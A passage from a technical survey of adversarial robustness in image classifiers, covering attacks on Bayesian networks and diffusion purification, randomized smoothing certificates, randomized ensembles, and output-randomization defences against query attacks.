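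Their own contribution is a more careful gradient estimate for attacks on any average that a Bayesian model predicts, including its uncertainty. If $\mu(x)$ is that average and the attacker wants to move it to a target $G$, the gradient of the squared distance is $2(\mu(x)-G)\nabla\mu(x)$. This is a product of two expectations, which the attacker has to estimate from separate sets of draws. Suppose two equally likely draws have values of 1 and 3 and slopes of 1 and −1, and the target is 0. The average value is 2 and the average slope is 0, so the true gradient is 0. Multiplying value and slope within each draw and then averaging gives −1, so the attack would change the input even though the true gradient is 0.

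Arce and colleagues also construct an attack that moves the whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses. Its gradient contains a ratio of two expectations, and estimating this ratio from any fixed number of draws gives a biased result. They remove the bias by choosing the number of draws at random and weighting the corrections from larger samples accordingly. They report that attacks on predictive uncertainty were particularly effective.

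*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats BNNs as models that need a defence. It compares new training methods for BNNs with standard adversarial training, and its tests include 50-step PGD, PGD+, and an attack that maximizes entropy.

Other evaluations still rely on weak tests. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a Bayesian network with an ordinary one and an ensemble on MNIST, but uses FGSM budgets of at most 0.05, a sixth of the usual 0.3. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies FGSM separately to each of 100 networks from the posterior and combines the outcomes. This measures how fragile the individual networks are. The BNN's averaged prediction could be more robust, as in the example with data on a line, so testing it requires a single perturbation computed against the average.

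## Classifiers that clean their input with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification, the defence that Yuezhang and Wei tested, adds Gaussian noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before an unmodified classifier labels the result. It can use an ordinary classifier and an existing diffusion model without training either on adversarial examples. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had used other generative models in a similar way and failed. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported that its version, DiffPure, was more robust than adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. Better attacks have since lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to about 42%.

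### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, one mixes training images with noise of varying strength and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimate the noise. After $t$ noising steps, an image $x$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Purification uses this formula to jump to a chosen step $t^*$, then goes back one step at a time:

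$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds some fresh noise $z_t$. DiffPure uses a continuous-time version, a stochastic differential equation, which in practice is also solved in many small steps.

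On CIFAR-10, DiffPure applies the first 100 of 1,000 noising steps. With the usual noise schedule, the image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. This is about 41 brightness levels, compared with the attacker's limit of 8 per pixel.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows, and they argue that the noise therefore washes out the perturbation. For a single image, though, the clean and attacked versions can still be far apart after this much noise is added. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a length of 3.48 on the −1 to 1 scale, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in any one direction. The perturbation therefore shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations in the perturbation's direction. The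 noise hides the change in each pixel but not the overall pattern, which the denoising network has to remove.

Their second theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. It bounds the distance between the purified and the clean image by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, when there is no purification.

### Gradients through a hundred random steps

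An attacker who wants the exact input gradient has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Each step runs a network with tens of layers, so the computation is thousands of layers deep and its gradients may vanish or explode. Each step also draws fresh noise, so the attacker has to average the gradient over repeated runs (EOT). An attack with 200 PGD steps, 20 runs per PGD step and 100 denoising steps per run uses the denoising network 400,000 times for a single image.

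Memory was the more immediate obstacle. Ordinary backpropagation stores all intermediate results, so its memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this on a related purifier and ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps. Evaluators have used four ways around it:

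- BPDA can treat the purifier as the identity function, as in the attack on JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make much larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity is a poor approximation.
- The adjoint method stores no intermediate results. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation back towards the noisy one, rebuilding the path along the way. Numerical errors can make the rebuilt path differ from the original, in which case the gradient belongs to slightly different images.
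- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker backpropagates through those.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that step. The gradient is exact, memory use hardly grows, and the computation takes about twice as long.

### DiffPure's accuracy under successive attacks

Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, averaging 20 draws for each gradient. When they attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack at 8/255, DiffPure classified 70.64% correctly. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data classified 65.24% correctly.

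Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient with a surrogate process instead of the adjoint method, and replaced AutoAttack with PGD using 200 steps and 20 draws per step. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy for each combination of gradient method and attack, with Nie and colleagues' own result at the top left.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD |
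|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

The better gradient lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by seven points, and PGD with the old gradient was weaker than AutoAttack. Switching to both PGD and the better gradient lowered accuracy by 24 points. With the better gradient, AutoAttack probably did worse than PGD partly because it stops at the first misclassification. BPDA was the weakest attack and left accuracy at 81.45%.

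Lee and Kim also found the adjoint method misleading on SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF's accuracy was 57.76%, compared with 53.69% for the same classifier without the defence. With gradients from direct backpropagation, it was 49.28%, so SODEF had made the classifier slightly less robust.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) reported almost the same accuracy for DiffPure, 46.88% at 8/255. They added a second loss that pushes the images in the denoising process away from the noisy images at the same noise level. The attacker then gets a signal from early in the chain that doesn't have to travel back through all the later steps. They also developed a form of checkpointing, although Du and colleagues describe the gradients used against DiffPure as adjoint-based.

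The 46.88% figure overstated the attack's success. Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack, saved its adversarial examples and classified them again with fresh noise. Accuracy was 55.49% with one purification per image and 61.57% when they averaged the predictions from 50. They attribute such discrepancies to attacks that record a success at the first misclassification. Averaging raised accuracy because many images still got the correct label from most purifications.

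With exact gradients, plain PGD works better and needs no additional loss. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, and measured 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps. Du and colleagues used 100 PGD steps and 20 draws on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 43.53% with one purification per image and 41.76% when they averaged over 50. Here averaging lowered accuracy, so the attack worked against the average prediction and did not depend on unlucky draws.

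The difference between the surrogate gradient's 46.84% and the exact gradient's 41.76% may be partly chance, because with 510 images an accuracy near 42% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Random draws add further variation. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

Exact gradients made a much larger difference to the energy-based purifier that Hill helped design for *Stochastic Security*. It cleans an image in 1,500 random steps, and its original evaluation, which used BPDA, reported 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother activations so they could differentiate it reliably. This version's accuracy was 49.80% when attacked using BPDA and 6.08% when attacked using exact gradients.

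### When one wrong answer is enough

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults even in attacks that used checkpointing. A rounding difference in a common software library could give the denoising network slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes. Earlier attacks also ran their random purifications one after another, which took so long that evaluators used few of them. *DiffBreak* ran them in parallel, using up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10. With these corrections, AutoAttack was much stronger than earlier studies had found, even when each final image was purified only once.

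They also report robust accuracy below 17.19% under a stricter rule, which *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also uses. The attack purifies the image several times at every step, typically ten, and succeeds if any one purification leads to a wrong label. A model that is right on 84% of independent purifications would get ten in a row right only 17% of the time. The 17.19% therefore doesn't contradict the 42%, which refers to the average prediction. The stricter rule suits an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, such as a spammer.

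The rule also affects which attack works best. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws is a problem when different purifications call for different perturbations, as with the two linear networks in the earlier example. Their attack focuses on the purifications that are easiest to fool. This makes at least one error more likely but may not change the average prediction. Kassis and colleagues report that such additions, including DiffAttack's second loss, weaken the attack once the gradients are correct.

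Kassis and colleagues also attacked a version of the defence that takes a majority vote over several purified copies. This version stayed partly robust to norm-bounded attacks. An attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, in smooth patterns, brought accuracy close to 0% even with voting, but it is not limited to a fixed norm budget such as 8/255, so its success cannot be compared with the other results.

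### Does the model remove the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues explained DiffPure's robustness mainly by the removal of perturbations, but one of their experiments pointed to randomness. When they kept the noise at the start and made the denoising deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *ADBM* reports that under attack with exact gradients, accuracy was 41.21% with deterministic denoising and 45.83% with random denoising. Random denoising seemed to add about 31 points in the first comparison and less than five in the second. The samplers differ somewhat, but the original attack seems to have been far too weak against the random version, though about strong enough against the deterministic one.

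Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested the role of randomness by giving the attacker the random numbers that the model would use. They built two versions of DiffPure for CIFAR-10. One adds random noise to the image at the start and again at every denoising step, while the other adds it only at the start and then denoises deterministically. The attacker knew the random numbers used at the start, those used during denoising, or both.

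The fully random version kept a large part of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, and lost most of it only when the attacker knew every random draw. The version with deterministic denoising lost almost all of its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise, because that was its only source of randomness. This agrees with the similar test by Yuezhang and Wei, in which the defence reused the attack's random numbers.

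Liu and colleagues conclude that purification works mainly by hiding the most effective attack direction and that diffusion models remove perturbations poorly. Their loss plots support the first conclusion, because the loss rises steeply along the direction computed for known random draws but only moderately along the direction averaged over many draws. An adversarially trained network, by contrast, has a flatter loss in all directions.

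The second part is harder to establish with this test. Noise can obscure a perturbation only if the attacker can't predict the noise. Once the attacker knows it, the noise is a fixed pattern added to the image. So the theory that noise washes out perturbations also predicts that robustness will collapse when the attacker knows all the draws. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that the initial noise provides all the robustness, since the fully random version stayed fairly robust when the attacker knew that noise.

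Part of the robustness that Liu and colleagues attribute to randomness was also due to their attack being short. They ran PGD for 20 steps, and DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten. Attacks with 100 or 200 steps and 20 draws gave much lower accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that the denoiser often fails to remove the perturbation completely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purified images respond to small changes in the input. The purifier more often smooths these changes into a consistent direction and seldom restores the original response. Liu and colleagues also trained diffusion models on adversarial perturbations and report consistent gains in robustness, which would be surprising if the models had already removed such perturbations well.

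Kassis and colleagues claim to prove that a gradient attack makes the purifier itself generate adversarial images. Their theorem treats the denoising network's parameters as depending on the input, but the weights never change. The theorem does show that the gradient passes through the denoising network, so a perturbation can exploit that network's errors as well as the classifier's. This holds for any differentiable preprocessing and doesn't determine how large a perturbation the attacker needs. They too attribute the robustness that remains under majority voting to randomness.

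### Newer purifiers

In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose the amount of noise separately for each image, because the usual 100 steps are too few for some attacked images and too many for others. In one example, the classifier labeled a purified image of a dog as a frog after 100 noising steps but recognized the dog after 60. They add more noise to images with a longer score, which is the gradient of the log-probability and is what the diffusion model is trained to approximate. The score tends to be longer for unusual images, and in their measurements its length grew with the size of the perturbation.

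They report that adding this method to DiffPure and two other purifiers raises accuracy on both clean images and images perturbed by an adaptive white-box attack. However, an attacker can also target the noise level, because a perturbation that keeps the norm of the score small reduces the noise added to the image. A strong evaluation has to account for how the perturbation affects both the noise level and the purified image.

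Some newer purifiers steer the denoising with the gradient of another function, or solve an optimization problem for each image. Attacking them involves differentiating a gradient, which requires second derivatives that standard software omits by default. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier checkpointing code left out this part of the gradient. *TARO* (2026) warns of the same problem with optimization-based purifiers and keeps the second derivatives in its own evaluation.

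Evaluations in 2026 still vary in rigour. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, uses adjoint gradients where it cannot compute full ones, and states that they are inexact. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) attacks its purifier with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. But it uses AutoAttack to compare the purifier with adversarial training. The paper notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, so this comparison is likely to favour the purifier.

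### Comparison with adversarial training

The table compares DiffPure's original results with those of Du and colleagues, who used exact gradients and averaged 50 purifications. The last column gives the result for the best adversarially trained network in Nie and colleagues' comparison that had the same architecture and used no extra data. The results in that column and DiffPure's original results both come from AutoAttack.

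| Dataset, classifier and budget | DiffPure, original | DiffPure, exact gradients | Adversarial training, up to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 70.64% | 41.76% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 78.58% | 77.65% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% | 39.25% |

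Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, DiffPure now trails by 23 points on CIFAR-10, where it previously led. Its accuracy is about the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network (44.04%) and far below that of the leading RobustBench model (73.71%). The ImageNet results are less precise because they come from only 100 images, and an attack longer than the 50 PGD steps used might lower the accuracy further.

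Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the stronger attack barely changed DiffPure's accuracy when the defence averaged 50 purifications. With a single purification, accuracy was 70.00%. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is less than a third of the $\ell_2$ length of a full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation at 8/255, so DiffPure's noise masks the smaller perturbation better, which may explain why the stronger attack had so little effect.

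Purification also has an advantage that a comparison at one budget doesn't show, which is that it isn't trained for a particular kind of perturbation. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 49.0% accuracy under such an attack, 19.2% under an $\ell_2$ attack of length 1 and 4.8% when the attacker shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively. The 70.0% is probably far too high, given later results at the same budget, and the other two figures come from the same evaluation, so they need retesting with exact gradients.

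## What randomness itself gives a defender

Purification kept some accuracy even against exact gradients, but it lost most of that protection once the attacker knew the random draws. Experiments alone cannot establish how much randomness would help against the best possible attack, because there may always be a stronger attack than those tested. A few mathematical results can establish this. Randomized smoothing has a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain length, and game theory gives conditions under which choosing between classifiers at random beats using any one of them.

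### The certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Earlier work had proved guarantees for this method, but they understated its robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. If $f$ returns class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ under noise, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ returns $A$ for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

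$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof for two classes asks how much harm a perturbation $\delta$ could do if $f$ were as unfavourable as possible. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Let $u$ be a copy's distance from the original image along the direction of $\delta$. The shift multiplies the probability density at that point by

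$$\exp\!\left(\frac{u\|\delta\|-\|\delta\|^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows with $u$. The copies that $f$ gets wrong therefore do the most damage if they all lie at the far end of the cloud, beyond $u=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In that worst case, the probability of $A$ after the shift is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$. It stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the formula for $R$ with $p_B=1-p_A$.

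With $\sigma=0.5$, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up at 0.1, the inverse normal CDF values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.64. After a perturbation of length 0.3, the top class still has a probability of at least 75%, while a perturbation of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

The result holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size. No larger radius can be guaranteed without further assumptions, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same class probabilities whose smoothed version changes its label. A particular network may be more robust than its radius suggests. Noise does not always add robustness. Smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves it unchanged, and $R$ is the distance to its decision boundary.

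### A guarantee for the average

The guarantee applies to $g$, which is a deterministic function of the image, although computing $g$ involves random numbers. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes it as a guarantee for an ensemble's prediction. The guarantee does not cover a model that classifies a single noisy copy of the image. In the example, such a model is wrong 10% of the time without an attack, and an attack at the edge of the radius might raise that to 50%.

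Nobody can compute $g$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. To certify an image, they guess the top class from 100 noisy copies and then use another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The sample size limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$.

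Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the model abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause the model to abstain without leaving the certified radius. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.6 might reduce the top-class probability to 53%. The label of $g$ would still be correct, but with 100 copies the model would usually abstain.

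The only security function of fresh noise here is to keep the attacker from knowing the noise vectors in advance. If the model reused 100 vectors that the attacker knew, the attacker could tailor the perturbation to them, and the vote would no longer be a fair sample.

A model's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. Cohen and colleagues reported it for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

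| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, so no future attack can reduce the 49%. Accuracy under a specific attack is only an upper bound. However, the noise lowers accuracy on unmodified images, and stronger noise lowers it further.

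### Gradient attacks on smoothed classifiers

A certified radius can still be far smaller than the true one, and a good attack shows how large the gap might be. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack called SmoothAdv for this purpose. It runs PGD on the loss of the mean prediction over $m$ noisy copies,

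$$-\log\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F(x'+\eta_i)_y\right),$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the base network's probability for the true class. Cohen and colleagues had suggested averaging the losses of the copies instead, which looks for an image that fools the base network under most noise draws. According to Salman and colleagues, that attack was not effective.

With one noisy copy of the input per step, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network without noise. The attack grew stronger as the number of copies rose to 128 and gained little beyond that. Salman and colleagues describe reusing the same noise vectors at every step. If they did so in this test, the one-copy attack probably fitted its perturbation to a single noise vector, much as the original attack on random resizing fitted a small set of sizes and positions.

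They also tried an estimator that needs no backpropagation. The gradient of the smoothed probability equals the average of $\eta\,F(x+\eta)_y/\sigma^2$, so an attacker can estimate it from outputs alone, even if the model returns only labels. The estimate is unbiased, but the attack was weak. They suspect high variance, and a rough calculation supports this. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.5$ and a top-class probability of 0.9, the smoothed gradient has a length of at most 0.35, or about 0.006 per entry. A single sample estimates each entry with a standard deviation of about 1.9, roughly 300 times as large, so an attacker would have to average about 90,000 samples to reduce the error to the size of the gradient itself.

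Salman and colleagues then trained the base network on SmoothAdv examples with added noise. The table shows the certified accuracy of the best model for each radius on CIFAR-10, without additional data.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network helped noticeably less, because it does not train the network to correctly classify noisy copies of an attacked image.

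On CIFAR-10, the new models' certified accuracy was higher than the old models' accuracy under SmoothAdv. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the new models are more robust whatever attacks appear later. Comparing two accuracies under attack could not establish this, because both would be upper bounds.

The guarantee is much weaker for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so the 24% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 also holds for that budget. The leading RobustBench model classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack. The real difference in robustness may be smaller, because the certificate also covers many perturbations that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker could not make. For a budget of 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images with a model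 that classified 86.2% correctly without an attack.

### Choosing a classifier at random

Smoothing averages over the noise, but a defender can instead pick one classifier at random and use its answer, relying on the attacker not knowing which one it will be. Suppose one perturbation fools classifier 1 but not classifier 2, and the opposite perturbation fools classifier 2 but not classifier 1. Either classifier on its own scores 0% under attack. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, the answer is right half the time. Unequal odds would help the attacker, who would target the classifier more likely to be picked.

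This protection is real, but a gradient attack can overstate it. Suppose the attacker changes the image by choosing a number $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the two classifiers' margins are $1-2\delta$ and $1+2\delta$. The average margin is always 1, so its gradient is zero everywhere. An attack that averages margins therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the measured accuracy is 100%, although $\delta=1$ would reduce it to 50%. If the attacker averages cross-entropy losses instead, the gradient is zero only at $\delta=0$. The average loss rises from 0.31 at that point to 0.68 at either end, so PGD works if it starts from a random point.

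A deterministic model that averages the two margins would be right for every $\delta$, so here averaging is more accurate than the coin toss. But if classifier 1's margin fell to −5 at $\delta=1$ while classifier 2's stayed at 1, the average would be −2 and the label would be wrong, while a coin toss would still pick the right classifier half the time.

In *Randomization Matters* (2020), Rafael Pinot and colleagues analysed robust classification as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if both sides play deterministically, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one performs better under mild conditions. They also built mixtures of two networks, training the second on adversarial examples for the first, and reported considerably higher accuracy under attack than with adversarial training.

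Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag disputed such results in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). They showed that PGD adapted to the randomness can fail on these ensembles even when adversarial examples exist. Their attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, moves towards each one's decision boundary, and keeps a move only if it does not make the ensemble more accurate. In the example, a move against classifier 1 fools half of the mixture, so ARC keeps it. With ARC, they found that randomized ensembles, including mixtures trained with Pinot's method, were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

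An even mixture of two classifiers with robust accuracies of 50% and 40% has a robust accuracy of at least 45%, their average, because an image on which only one classifier is robust contributes half a correct answer. The mixture exceeds 45% only if there are images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. Each of these images also contributes half a correct answer, so they must make up more than 10% of the test set for the mixture to beat the better classifier's 50%. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which makes such images less common.

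### When a deterministic classifier does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues, 2023) shows when a randomized ensemble outperforms all of its members. It also proves that for every randomized binary classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust.

The second result can be proved by treating the randomized model as a random choice among deterministic ones. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the randomized model returns class 1. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic model that returns class 1 whenever $q(x)>t$. Drawing $t$ uniformly at random for each prediction reproduces the original model, since $q(x)$ exceeds $t$ with probability $q(x)$. Against an image of class 1, the attacker's best perturbation makes $q$ as small as possible, whatever the threshold. The randomized model's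 robust accuracy is therefore the average of the threshold models' robust accuracies, and at least one of them must reach that average.

The two classifiers above give only two distinct threshold models. One returns class 1 if either classifier does, and the other only if both do. If images of both classes have the same weakness, the first model is always right on class 1 under attack and always wrong on class 2. When 60% of the images belong to class 1, it scores 60%, compared with 50% for the coin toss. When the classes are equally common, both score 50%.

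Random choice can still be useful despite the theorem. The proof covers only two classes, and the deterministic model requires $q(x)$, which means running every member of the ensemble or sampling many draws, whereas the coin toss requires running only one network.

The theorem is also compatible with Pinot and colleagues' result, despite the apparent conflict, because their attacker incurs a penalty for perturbing an image, which can change the outcome. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from an error and loses 0.6 for a perturbation. Attacking a deterministic classifier that will certainly fail gives a net gain of 0.4. Attacking the even mixture has an expected gain of 0.5 before the penalty, which is less than the penalty itself, so the attacker leaves the image alone and the mixture is always right. Neither threshold model achieves this, because each is certain to fail on one of the classes.

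### How many attempts the attacker gets

How robust a randomized model appears also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The table shows the attacker's chance of success for two perturbations, one that fools the model on 30% of independent draws and one that fools it on 70%. The vote is between two classes.

| The attack succeeds if the model is wrong on | Fools 30% of draws | Fools 70% of draws |
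|---|---|---|
| A single draw | 30% | 70% |
| At least one of ten draws | 97% | over 99.99% |
| A majority of 101 draws | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| All of ten draws | 0.0006% | 2.8% |

Under the strictest rule, which Athalye and colleagues used on random resizing, a perturbation that fools most draws nearly always counts as a failed attack. The rule was a fair way to show that their attack was overwhelming, but a defender who adopted it could make a weak model look strong. The most lenient rule, which some attacks on diffusion purification used, is appropriate for an attacker who keeps trying.

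In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Keane Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than its deterministic counterpart, and that designers should avoid it where possible if attackers have white-box access. For example, two models could both have a robust accuracy of 70% on 1,000 images. If the deterministic model always fails on the same 300 images, an attacker gains nothing by submitting an image again. If the randomized model fails on 30% of draws for every image, an attacker who tries each image ten times will break about 972 of them.

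An attacker can cause an error by submitting the same unmodified image repeatedly. If a model mislabels a clean image on 1% of draws, 100 submissions have a 63% chance of producing at least one error. A defender could derive the model's random numbers from a secret key and the image, so that the same file always gets the same answer. But changing one pixel by a single brightness step would produce a new draw.

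Lucas and colleagues also argue that removing randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate without weakening one that is truly robust. This is plausible for a model that averages many draws, since its prediction is already nearly deterministic. But a model that relies on a single draw would lose some protection if the attacker had only one attempt, or if a failed attempt had serious consequences, such as a blocked account.

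### Random outputs against query attacks

Many deployed models return only scores or labels to users. Randomness in the scores can disrupt query attacks such as ZOO and Square Attack while leaving the classifier almost unchanged.

In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) add Gaussian noise to the probabilities that the model returns. A finite-difference attack such as ZOO changes one pixel by $h$ in each direction and divides the difference in loss by $2h$, which magnifies the noise. If the noise gives each loss value a standard deviation of 0.01 and $h$ is 0.0001, the slope has an error of about 71. For a true slope of 1, the attacker would need to average 5,000 repetitions to reduce the error to the size of the slope. With an $h$ of 0.01, however, the error is only 0.7 without any repetition, and the slope over this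 longer distance can still be good enough to guide an attack.

The noise can also change the label when the two leading classes are close. If the noise in each probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, it reverses a lead of 0.2 about 0.2% of the time and a lead of 0.02 about 39% of the time.

Khan and colleagues argue that averaging cannot fully remove the error, because the attack takes the logarithm of the noisy probabilities. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, then approximately

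$$\mathbb E[\log(p+\text{noise})] \approx \log p-\frac{s^2}{2p^2}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $s=0.03$, the average logarithm is too low by 0.045, however many queries the attacker makes. But if the attacker averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

In tests, the defence substantially reduced the success of ZOO, even when the attacker averaged over the noise and ran twice as many iterations. A white-box attacker overcame it by averaging over a few samples. The noise had made adversarial examples harder to find through queries but had not removed them.

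### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all logits by a random positive factor, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. This preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same, but the confidence changes a lot. Suppose a two-class model has a logit margin of 2 and the attacker finds a change to the input that lowers it to 1.9. If the factor is 2 for the first query and 5 for the second, the reported confidence rises from 98.2% to 99.99%, and the attacker discards a helpful change.

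On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image. The defence cut the attack's success rate to 59.85% with factors from 0.5 to 10, and to 43.05% with factors up to 1,000. The defence never changes a label, so all the adversarial examples still exist. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has little effect on attacks that use only labels, which usually need many more queries.

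They also tested an attacker who repeats each query and averages the outputs. The table gives the success rates of Square Attack and includes, for comparison, a defence that adds weak noise to the input. The last three rows come from a different sample of images.

| Queries per step | Factor 0.5 to 10 | Factor 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% | 56.76% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% | 82.70% |
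| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% | 96.97% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% | 92.79% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% | 83.69% |

The jump from 42.53% to 75.73% is probably too large to come from averaging alone, so other settings may have changed along with the sample. The trend is clear for the narrower range of factors, where averaging raised the success rate from 40% to 74%, and 74% may not be the limit. If the total is fixed at 10,000 queries, using 100 per step leaves only 100 steps. Having too few steps would explain why the attack on input noise weakened after 25 queries per step.

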